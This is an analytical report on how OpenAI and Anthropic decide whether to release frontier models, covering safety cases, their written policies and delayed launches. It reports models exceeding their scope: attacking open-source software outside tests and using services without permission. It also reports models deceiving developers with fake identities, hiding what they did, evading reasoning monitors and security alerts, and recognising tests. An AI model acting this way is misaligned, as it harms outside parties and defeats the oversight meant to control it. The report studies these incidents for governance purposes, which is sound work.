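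The vague standard has had some effect in practice. OpenAI says it held back certain large training runs for future versions of Astra until they met new safety and security requirements, and restarted the main one only on 28 August. But outsiders cannot predict when the company will decide to wait.

### Safety cases

Engineers in other dangerous industries have long used a more explicit method, the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a reasoned, defensible argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The developer states a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims that would together establish it, and attaches evidence to each. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents safety cases as one way for AI developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

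For Astra, the main claim might be that releasing the model with its current safeguards poses no unacceptable risk of a severe cyberattack. An illustrative breakdown would be:

- Ordinary users can't reliably get help with serious attacks.
- OpenAI will notice and stop the few who do before they cause severe harm.
- Vetted users with wider access won't misuse it.
- Astra won't carry out attacks on its own, or monitors will stop it if it tries.
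- Nobody can steal the weights.

A critic can then challenge one claim at a time. The evidence for the fourth claim would include the honeypot test, and the critic could object that the test involved only two planted targets. OpenAI admits this limitation in the system card, but in a safety case it would also have to show why the claim still holds, by citing other evidence or by relying more on the monitors.

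Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is close to this form. In the section on misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend), Anthropic argues from eight numbered claims to an overall level of risk. The first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Others are that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has not noticed is very unlikely. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than it believes.

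Writing the claims down shows how doubts add up. If a conclusion needed eight independent claims and each had a 95% chance of being true, there would be only about a 66% chance that all eight were true. Anthropic's argument is stronger than that because some claims are backups for others. For instance, Claim 5 is that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe even if some kinds of misalignment were present. A backup is worth less if the same mistake could undermine both it and what it backs up, as with the classifier and the refusals.

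Reviewers can also see when an explicit argument fails. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's February 2026 argument that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research was very low. METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this. A bare statement that risks are sufficiently low would be hard to review in this way.

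A safety case still requires somebody to decide how much risk is acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI*, for example, uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk. The developer also usually writes the case and chooses what goes in it. Engineers making the case for a new aircraft can draw on decades of accident records, but no such records exist for a model that finds zero-days by itself. A well-organized case may therefore look stronger than its evidence justifies.

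### Later evidence on the judgements

The most direct challenge to OpenAI's account of Astra comes from AISI, which tested the model before release and published its own account on 28 September. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes giving Astra difficult hacking challenges in a world simulated by other AI models. Internet access appeared to be on by accident, and earlier attempts at the challenge had failed. Astra sometimes targeted open-source software outside the exercise. This is a supply-chain attack because anyone who later installs the software also gets the malicious code. Astra also invented fake identities to deceive developers. It behaved this way more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

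Astra did better than Sol on OpenAI's honeypots and worse in AISI's simulations. The instructions seem to explain much of the difference. OpenAI's system card reports such behaviour in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in bounds, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra appears to respect a stated limit far more reliably than one it has to infer. This is somewhat reassuring for customers who write careful instructions, but many customers won't write them.

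AISI had turned off the classifiers meant to block this behaviour, so the released product may not behave this way. The simulations still show how much the safeguards outside the model have to stop, and they weaken OpenAI's position that the model's own alignment is the main protection against unauthorised action, with monitoring as a backup.

Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and it might have behaved better in a real one, but an incident with another company's model gives some reason to doubt this. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had real internet access and its cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. When AISI later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated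 person, the rate of attacks did not fall.

Monitors matter more when a model's alignment is in doubt, and Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. AISI found that without any written reasoning, Astra had a time horizon of 30.9 minutes on competition maths problems, against 3.6 for Sol, although some of the problems may have been in its training data. A model that can do more without writing out its reasoning gives a monitor less to check. Astra also has more control over the reasoning it does write. When that reasoning was of moderate length, Astra followed instructions about its form or content 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol. Monitors that see actions as well as reasoning still do much better. When OpenAI told Astra to commit sabotage in secret, a sensitive monitor of this kind caught nearly every case. The production system did less well, and Astra sometimes avoided triggering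 the top-priority alert that pages the security team.

OpenAI decided to release Astra anyway, because it judged the model more likely than Sol to respect safety restrictions. Part of the evidence was a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, in which Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. However, OpenAI identified misbehaviour in that simulation by judging the model's written reasoning. If Astra's reasoning reveals less than Sol's, some of the drop in flags could come from misbehaviour that the judge missed. The honeypot result doesn't have this problem, since an attack on a planted target leaves a trace whatever the model writes.

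Safeguards can also stop working without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's document, points to an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers that the company had not spotted earlier. When it disclosed the gap, Anthropic also raised its retrospective assessment of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low". A classifier's test score is irrelevant for any period or product in which the classifier isn't running properly, so judging whether safeguards are good enough requires regular checks after launch.

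METR's review of the misalignment section in the same risk report, published in October, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Its main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough, and it gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. The review called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did.

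If they are right, the conclusion will not hold for long, because limited capability is the one protection that disappears as models improve. The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote, though it redacted nothing. METR got much more non-public data for its next assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which appeared in November. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

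## What do the written policies require, and who can stop a launch?

The published policies name the people who make these judgements, and the wording determines how much freedom those people have. OpenAI's policy bars it from releasing a model that crosses a threshold until the company finds the safeguards sufficient. Anthropic's current policy mostly sets out what the company plans to do and what it thinks every frontier developer should do, and it contains few such bans. At both companies the chief executive has a decisive say, and no outsider has to agree before a launch.

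### The texts in force

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also have safety frameworks, and developers borrow from one another. OpenAI says that Meta's framework helped shape its criteria for which abilities to track, and that its own internal reports on capabilities and safeguards are similar to Anthropic's. But Mythos Preview and Astra came from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose policies have become very different.

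OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework dates from 15 April 2025. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company promised to revise it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the rewrite comes as models approach or reach thresholds in a document that mostly dates back to 2023. OpenAI (2026) also published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit new laws, but it still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation.

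Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, the fourth revision since the company rewrote the whole text in February.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities covered | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research |
| Does crossing a threshold forbid release? | Yes, at High and at Critical; Critical also halts development | Not by itself; a duty to delay depends on what competitors are doing |
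| What allows release | A finding that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | A finding that the benefits justify the risks |
| Typical wording | "must have", "require" | "will" for the company's own plans, "should" for the industry |
| Who can change the policy | The chief executive, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |

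OpenAI's framework requires safeguards to achieve a result but lets staff choose which ones to use for each launch. The safeguards listed in its appendix are only examples. For each safeguard, staff are also supposed to choose a way of measuring how well it works and an "efficacy threshold", which is in effect a pass mark. OpenAI may therefore have had pass marks for Astra's safeguards, but outsiders can't tell because the framework doesn't require the company to publish them.

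The rules for Critical are less complete. The halt on development lasts until OpenAI has specified protections that would meet a "Critical standard", but the 2025 text contains no such standard. OpenAI wrote then that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It was still relying on the 2025 text when it declared Astra Critical on 1 September 2026, so it had worked out what Critical required while preparing the model for launch. The safeguards may have been good, but nobody could compare them with a standard written beforehand.

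For each of its four thresholds, Anthropic's policy instead separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations are demanding. For example, when models can help people with basic technical training make known biological weapons, a developer "should make a strong argument" that small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. But Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". This position replaced the promise in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate protections.

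Some of Anthropic's own plans are firm. The company "will maintain or improve" its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, which include classifiers, vetting for users who get exemptions, and rewards for people who report jailbreaks. Launching a model of this kind without comparable protections would break the policy. Other plans are explicitly goals, which Anthropic publishes in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades itself on. One goal was to build an internal system that finds at least as many serious jailbreaks as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met that goal on 6 October, almost three months early. If it had missed the date, it would have had to report this but not hold back a model.

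The two companies also apply different tests to the risk that remains. OpenAI asks whether it is small enough. Anthropic has to explain in its periodic Risk Reports whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, so it could accept the same residual risk for a very useful model and reject it for a less useful one. Most people arguably think about dangerous technology this way. Anthropic's test is harder to enforce, though, because a more capable model will usually bring larger benefits as well as larger risks, and a company is unlikely to underestimate the benefits of its own product.

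### Cyber ability in the two policies

OpenAI tracks an ability closely if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible path from the ability to severe harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the ability. The harm must meet OpenAI's definition of severe. It must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021. Finally, the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025 because the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm.

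OpenAI says cyber ability meets the criteria because automated attacks could upset the balance between attackers and defenders. It also says it could lose its ability to "track and mitigate all other risks" if a model that hacks well and works on its own for long periods got past the company's own controls. This second reason has no equivalent in biology.

None of Anthropic's four thresholds concerns cyberattacks. The policy does not explain why, but part of the reason may be that Anthropic wrote it for catastrophic risks, by which it means things like "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". A cyberattack that did $300 billion of damage would be severe under OpenAI's definition but might not be catastrophic under Anthropic's. Anthropic addresses lesser harms in other documents, such as the usage policy its customers must follow.

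Hacking skill can still matter indirectly. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI covers systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets and some capacity for subterfuge, and such a system could do more damage if it were also good at hacking. But a model with Astra's cyber abilities could go on general release without those abilities crossing any Anthropic threshold. This fits what Anthropic wrote about Mythos Preview, which it chose to hold back.

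A formal threshold gives critics a standard to hold the company to. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, critics could have called the decision reckless but could not have pointed to a cyber threshold it had ignored.

### How OpenAI decides

Once the Safety Advisory Group decides that a model crosses a threshold, it reviews the Safeguards Report. It can then recommend deployment, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose extra protections or a more limited release. OpenAI wants the group's requests to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still dealing with the risk.

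The group only advises. OpenAI's leadership, defined in the framework as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, including whether to accept any residual risk. Leadership can also act without the group, and OpenAI writes in the framework that the group does not have the ability to "filibuster".

The chief executive's side also controls who gives the advice. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, decides whether to reappoint them, and appoints the chair, who makes the final decision when the group needs one. A member who often recommended delay could lose the seat within a year. Nothing suggests this has happened, but members have less protection than, say, judges or central bankers.

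The board of directors sits above the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee gets "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and require reports. Where necessary, the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. The framework gives no one else the power to overrule the chief executive. A launch does not need the board's approval, so it goes ahead unless the directors intervene.

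For major launches, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, its evaluations in each tracked area and its reasons for deploying. If the model is above High, it also describes the safeguards. It may summarise or redact any of this to protect safety or its intellectual property. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, so they could find out that the chief executive had overruled the group, but the framework does not expressly require OpenAI to tell the public.

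### How Anthropic decides

Anthropic's process centres on the Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. Internal experts draft it, and other staff look for weaknesses in the method and gaps in the evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment.

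The officer also approves relevant decisions about individual models. On paper, this gives the officer more power than OpenAI's advisory group, because the officer's approval is part of the decision. The extent of that power in practice is unclear, because the policy does not specify who appoints the officer or what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. The officer also interprets the policy, oversees its implementation and receives reports of breaches, which is a lot of responsibility for one employee.

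The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees separate from Anthropic's management, normally hear about the decision afterwards. But both must explicitly approve the Risk Report if a major part of the case for going ahead is that the model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose much the same risk. This is Anthropic's strictest check, and it applies to the argument that a company under competitive pressure is most likely to use as an excuse.

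The policy gives neither the board nor the trust an express veto over ordinary decisions, though a company's board can usually overrule its chief executive. The trust can demand an outside review of a Risk Report and has to approve the reviewers. The board has to approve changes to the policy, in consultation with the trust. At OpenAI, policy changes follow the same process as launches, so the chief executive can approve them unless the board intervenes.

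Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each launch, but it promises a separate analysis whenever it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. It has 30 days to publish an analysis for a model that it uses only internally if the model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research. Anthropic can redact the public versions of Risk Reports but must disclose that it has done so. At least 200 employees get the full text. Until July, all staff with regular clearance got it, and Anthropic says it narrowed the group because some of the information is highly sensitive.

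The chief executive can also stop launches without using these procedures. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The policy sets no specific condition for ending such a pause.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

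OpenAI's stricter wording faced its first serious test in February 2026, when the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says this was the first launch the company treated as High in cybersecurity, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached that threshold. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less guarded in a post on X quoted by Fortune (2026), calling it "our first model that hits 'high'" for cybersecurity.

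A few days later the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and thereby violating a California law that bars misleading statements about compliance. According to Fortune, the group said the framework required safeguards against misalignment for a model rated High for cybersecurity, such as protections against the model deceiving people or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before deployment. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", but said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

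Both sides can cite the framework's text, but on a plain reading the Midas Project is right. The framework's table of thresholds describes the risk from each ability in one column and lists the safeguards in the next. For High cyber ability, OpenAI lists misalignment safeguards of its High standard as a requirement for large-scale internal use of a model, with no condition about autonomy. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the risk column, where OpenAI describes how an autonomous model might get round its technical safeguards. They therefore set a condition on that one risk, not on the whole list of safeguards.

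OpenAI's reading does explain why the High threshold for biology, unlike the one for cybersecurity, doesn't require misalignment safeguards, which seems odd on the plain reading. The most likely reason for the difference is that a model capable of hacking poses an extra danger to OpenAI's own controls. The framework mentions that danger only for models with long-range autonomy, so it would make sense to require the safeguards only for those models.

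The appendix narrows the gap between the two readings, because one accepted way to meet the misalignment standard is to show that the model lacks the ability to act autonomously. If GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability, OpenAI could have satisfied the Midas Project's reading by documenting the evidence. The dispute is therefore largely about the burden of proof. Under the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI had to show that the model was not autonomous or add safeguards, whereas under OpenAI's reading the requirement applied only if the model was autonomous. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity on suspicion alone, and treating autonomy the same way would have been consistent.

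Under either reading, the complaint has a weakness, because the disputed line covers large-scale internal deployment, not public release. A public launch alone could not break that requirement, though OpenAI could have broken it by using the model widely among its own staff.

OpenAI could have settled the question earlier. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch's commentary on the 2025 framework, had already put the word "probably" beside the misalignment safeguards in its list of what High cyber ability triggers. OpenAI instead published its clarification in the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex, interpreting the rule in its own favour at the same launch the rule applied to. The framework provides no independent body to hear an appeal.

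In July, after OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face during testing, some experts again doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented the safeguards against misalignment for internal use, Fortune reported. In August, OpenAI disclosed that its monitoring had not covered every training run and internal use in which models had tools. That does not prove a breach, because the framework mentions monitoring only as one possible safeguard, and OpenAI could argue that a test is not a large-scale deployment. But the attack was the kind of harm those safeguards are meant to prevent, so the narrow reading looks less wise than it did in February.

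### Deciding on one's own product

The people who decide whether to release a model work for the company that earns money from it. Over many decisions, they will probably lean towards release, even if they are honest and each decision seems sound to them at the time. The evidence about a model's risks is usually mixed, and the standard is vague enough that reasonable people could decide either way. Releasing the model brings revenue and keeps the company ahead of its rivals, while most of the harm from a mistake would fall on people outside the company.

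Some evidence counts against this. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High without being sure that it was, and slowed its work on Astra before confirming that the model was Critical. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He is an interested party, but the decision on Mythos Preview supports his account. These cases show that the companies sometimes decide against their immediate commercial interest, but not how often they should have done so and didn't, because outsiders can't tell a dangerous release that happens to cause no disaster from a safe one.

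The people who do the safety work also depend on the company. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relates a *Financial Times* report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The framework would not prevent such a reorganisation, because it gives duties to the Safety Advisory Group and to leadership but does not guarantee the group a staff.

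*Board oversight.* Directors are further from the product than the chief executive, and at OpenAI they can reverse a launch. But they are also responsible for the company's business, and they rely largely on information from the managers they oversee. They also tend to get involved late. Anthropic's board normally learns of a decision after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have made it, and OpenAI's framework doesn't require directors to review the decision before launch. A board can still withdraw a model that runs on the company's servers, but it can't undo an attack that somebody has already carried out with it. Board oversight is most useful in the one case where Anthropic requires explicit approval in advance.

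Anthropic has detailed rules for outside review. A reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the individual reviewers must have no close personal relationships with its staff. Reviewers see everything except what Anthropic has to withhold for legal reasons, have 30 days to comment, and can publish criticism as long as they don't disclose confidential information. These are good terms, but Anthropic has to grant them only if the trust asks, or if both a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version is so heavily redacted that readers could not judge the conclusions for themselves. METR's October review of the misalignment section had weaker terms, because Anthropic could veto what the reviewers wrote.

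Even a full review can't stop a launch. Reviewers comment on a report that covers several months and several models, and their comments may appear after those models have been on sale for some time. OpenAI has outsiders test a model's abilities if it decides that the launch warrants it and suitable testers are available. Astra got a good deal of outside testing, but the next model may not get any. Anthropic's August Risk Report also includes a review of the misalignment assessment written by Claude, the company's own model, so that review can hardly count as independent.

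Anthropic has recently gone further than its written policy by letting in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei says they have started work. They should notice problems sooner than a reviewer who receives a finished report, and they will see what the company left out of the report. Version 3.4 of the policy does not mention them, so it gives them no say in a launch.

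*Protection for staff.* Employees know the most about what happened before a launch, and both companies have channels for them to report breaches. Anthropic's rules are more specific. Staff can report anonymously and choose among recipients, one of whom must be a board member if the complaint is about the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board gets quarterly updates. Anthropic promises to protect staff from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. In March, it published an expanded version of these rules, which also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach. In its framework, OpenAI promises to track and investigate reports and correct any problems it substantiates, and refers to a separate policy for the details.

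These channels work best for precise rules. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anyone who knew the dates could have spotted the missed deadline. An employee who thinks that Astra's safeguards did not "sufficiently minimize" the risk can report a disagreement but not a breach, because the framework leaves that judgement to the chief executive. Anthropic's staff face the same difficulty if they dispute a decision that a model's benefits justify its risks.

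The missed deadline also shows that a company can loosen its own rule, however precise, once the rule becomes inconvenient. Anthropic both broke the rule and changed it, extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six. It disclosed the breach and the change, and gave a plausible explanation, that the shorter interval had led to rushed work.

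## Which launches have been delayed or cancelled, and why?

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI publicly held back three of their most capable models. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April, although its policy did not require it to. OpenAI slowed GPT-6 Astra in August, as its own policy required. In September, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more deceptive than the model already on sale and more likely to go beyond its instructions. In each case, the company released the model or a replacement within nine weeks of the public announcement.

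### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February. On 7 April, the company published the model's system card, its first for a model it did not intend to release generally. It offered Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software infrastructure, for cybersecurity use only.

In the system card, Anthropic attributes the decision largely to the model's skill at hacking and states in a footnote that it did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy. In its risk assessment, the company considered the four risks that the policy covers and judged that catastrophic risk remained low. It thought the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons would stay low "even if we were to release the model for general availability", though it was substantially uncertain about this. It also considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned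 model so far by essentially every available measure. On Anthropic's own reading, the policy therefore allowed it to sell the model in April.

Anthropic held back Mythos Preview from general release at its own discretion. Later events suggest that it was waiting mainly for better safeguards, and less to give defenders a head start. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Anthropic said at the time of the preview that wider access would depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class, with safeguards that Mythos Preview lacked.

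Fable 5's main safeguard reroutes requests that look risky to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that isn't capable enough to carry out the dangerous ones. This applies to certain requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and to suspected distillation, in which somebody trains a rival model on another model's answers. Organisations that already had Mythos Preview got Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some of the safeguards lifted.

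Defenders had a nine-week head start before Fable 5 came out, so the dates alone don't show which of the two reasons delayed the release. But the condition Axios reports concerned safeguards, not how many flaws Anthropic's partners had fixed. If Anthropic had had the rerouting system in April, it would probably have released a public version sooner. The public version was available only briefly at first, because the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models from 12 June to 1 July.

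### GPT-6 Astra

Astra's delay began with the two-week training pause after the attack on Hugging Face. Astra played no part in the attack, and OpenAI later concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented it. This first pause therefore concerned how OpenAI trained and tested its models, and it is little evidence about whether Astra was fit for customers.

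The release gate took effect on the night of 6 August, when OpenAI decided it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber abilities, which it announced the next day. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was Critical and declared the safeguards sufficient. Two days later it released the model to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders. Paying ChatGPT customers and developers were due to get access "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

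OpenAI says it delayed "parts of Astra's development and release". On the development side, besides the two-week pause, it held up:

- from 7 August, internal work with Astra that did not yet meet new security requirements;
- larger runs of reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for good results) for future versions of Astra, the main one until 28 August;
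- some smaller experimental training runs, which were still on hold on 1 September.

OpenAI delayed the launch while it strengthened and tested its protections, then limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

The work on safeguards better explains when the first version of Astra came out. On 7 August, OpenAI said it had scaled up its safeguard testing to suit a deployment with Critical abilities. Holding back the large training runs can't explain the timing, because those runs were for later versions.

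A written policy played a larger role in this hold than in the other two. The Next Web (2026) also reports that the Critical level prompted OpenAI to slow the release. But OpenAI had not written down what protections a Critical model needed, so its leaders had to use their own judgement to decide when to end the hold.

OpenAI released Astra only two days after it was rated Critical, but the company had already spent 25 days treating it as a model that might be Critical.

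Axios reports that OpenAI called the decline in its ability to monitor Astra serious, but the company released the model without extending the hold to fix the problem.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

Twenty-five days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI held back the model's first upgrade because it was worse at staying within what the user intended. At the release, Amelia Glaese, a research vice-president at the company, had told reporters that OpenAI had taken a lot of care to teach Astra to do this.

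OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, according to Rojas's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026). On 28 September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had called off the release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". In the week before the report, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions.

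In *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations*, the blogger Reece (2026) quotes the *Journal*, to which Jain described two problems with the model. It did worse than GPT-6 Astra on tests of alignment. It also had trouble with what OpenAI calls scope authorisation, pushing ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission and sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) adds that the model was more deceptive than earlier versions and did not tell people about things it had or hadn't done.

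These faults seem to have come with an improvement. Jain said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). An agent updating a customer's records, for example, might find that it lacks permission to open a file, and could either stop and ask or look for another way in. Training that rewards finished work may make the agent more useful on ordinary obstacles but also more likely to bypass the permission restriction. In the statement Kobie quotes, Jain called this a trade-off between staying within scope and "avoiding laziness".

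OpenAI did not cite a new dangerous ability as the reason for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6 Astra was already Critical in cybersecurity, and OpenAI had released it partly because tests suggested that the model itself respected restrictions. That part of the argument was weaker for GPT-6.1 Astra. Safeguards that depend on a model's good behaviour protect less when its behaviour gets worse, so OpenAI's policy could have required the hold even though the model crossed no new threshold.

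It isn't clear whether OpenAI reasoned this way. In her quoted remarks, Jain cites a high bar for safety and alignment but doesn't mention a rule in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's leaders may have been applying the framework's vague standard or going beyond it, but either way they had to judge how much worse was acceptable.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the decision sound routine. *Altman：GPT-6.1 Astra安全不达标，没有IPO时间线，OpenAI不受Muse的威胁*, a report by 杨 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, says he explained that OpenAI often builds a model, finds that it falls short, improves it and then releases it. OpenAI did have ordinary commercial reasons to wait, since customers don't want an agent that hides what it did. But the agent might also enter outsiders' systems without permission, and a customer whose task got done might not mind that. The hold was therefore at least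 partly about safety, even if quality control alone might have led to the same decision.

News outlets disagreed about whether OpenAI had delayed or cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Associated Press wrote that the company was "delaying" it. The Deccan Chronicle ran an AFP report under the headline *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026), and the Otago Daily Times used the headline *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cites the *New York Times* as saying that OpenAI had scrapped the release.

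GPT-6.1 Astra is better described as cancelled than delayed. On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Rojas calls the first upgrade to GPT-6 Astra. For customers, the effect was closer to a delay. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have come out in October, they waited 17 to 47 days longer for an upgrade.

The hold applied only to GPT-6.1 Astra, not to the whole GPT-6.1 generation. OpenAI released the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol at DevDay, its developer conference, the day after the news about Astra. On 26 October, it published safety results for GPT-6.1 Terra in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), including tests of whether the model deceives users and whether it attacks a honeypot. OpenAI therefore had a way to check related models for faults like those that stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

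OpenAI also kept GPT-6 Astra on sale. On the day the hold became public, AISI published its finding that this older model sometimes attacked software outside its assigned exercise. Holding the upgrade while selling the older model is consistent with requiring an upgrade to be at least as safe as the model it replaces, but harder to reconcile with a fixed limit on how often any model may act outside its assigned task.

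### What OpenAI said had changed in GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's evidence for releasing GPT-6.2 Astra also looks like a comparison with the model on sale, GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, highlights a system card finding that GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly agentic ones. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI cancelled, had done worse on alignment than GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI seems to have reversed most of that decline. This is an inference, since the highlight doesn't compare the new models with GPT-6.1 Astra.

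The recovery was incomplete because the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. For example, an agent that couldn't run half of the checks on a program might report that the program was finished without mentioning those checks. This resembles GPT-6.1 Astra's failure to tell people what it had not done. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) gives the problem, which it calls "Blocker Deception", its own page. The highlights don't show whether the fault was milder than in GPT-6.1 Astra.

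Three other findings were unfavourable. The new models were initially easier to jailbreak, so OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse, but Mowshowitz describes this as only a partial fix. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

Mowshowitz argues that similar alignment scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests become more misleading over time and the challenge grows. His first reason is especially persuasive here. If models behave better when they suspect a test, and the new model suspects tests more often, it could score the same while behaving worse in real use. The scores don't show that it does, but they are weaker evidence of good behaviour than the same scores were in September.

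OpenAI also tightened its cyber safeguards, but it did so because the new models were better at hacking, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). Tighter filters on what users can ask for would not have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra from exceeding its instructions on an innocent task.

GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released externally that met its High threshold for AI self-improvement. Mowshowitz notes that the company increased its monitoring and checked the model's alignment in response. By contrast, OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra without announcing that the model had crossed a new threshold.

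### Earlier cases

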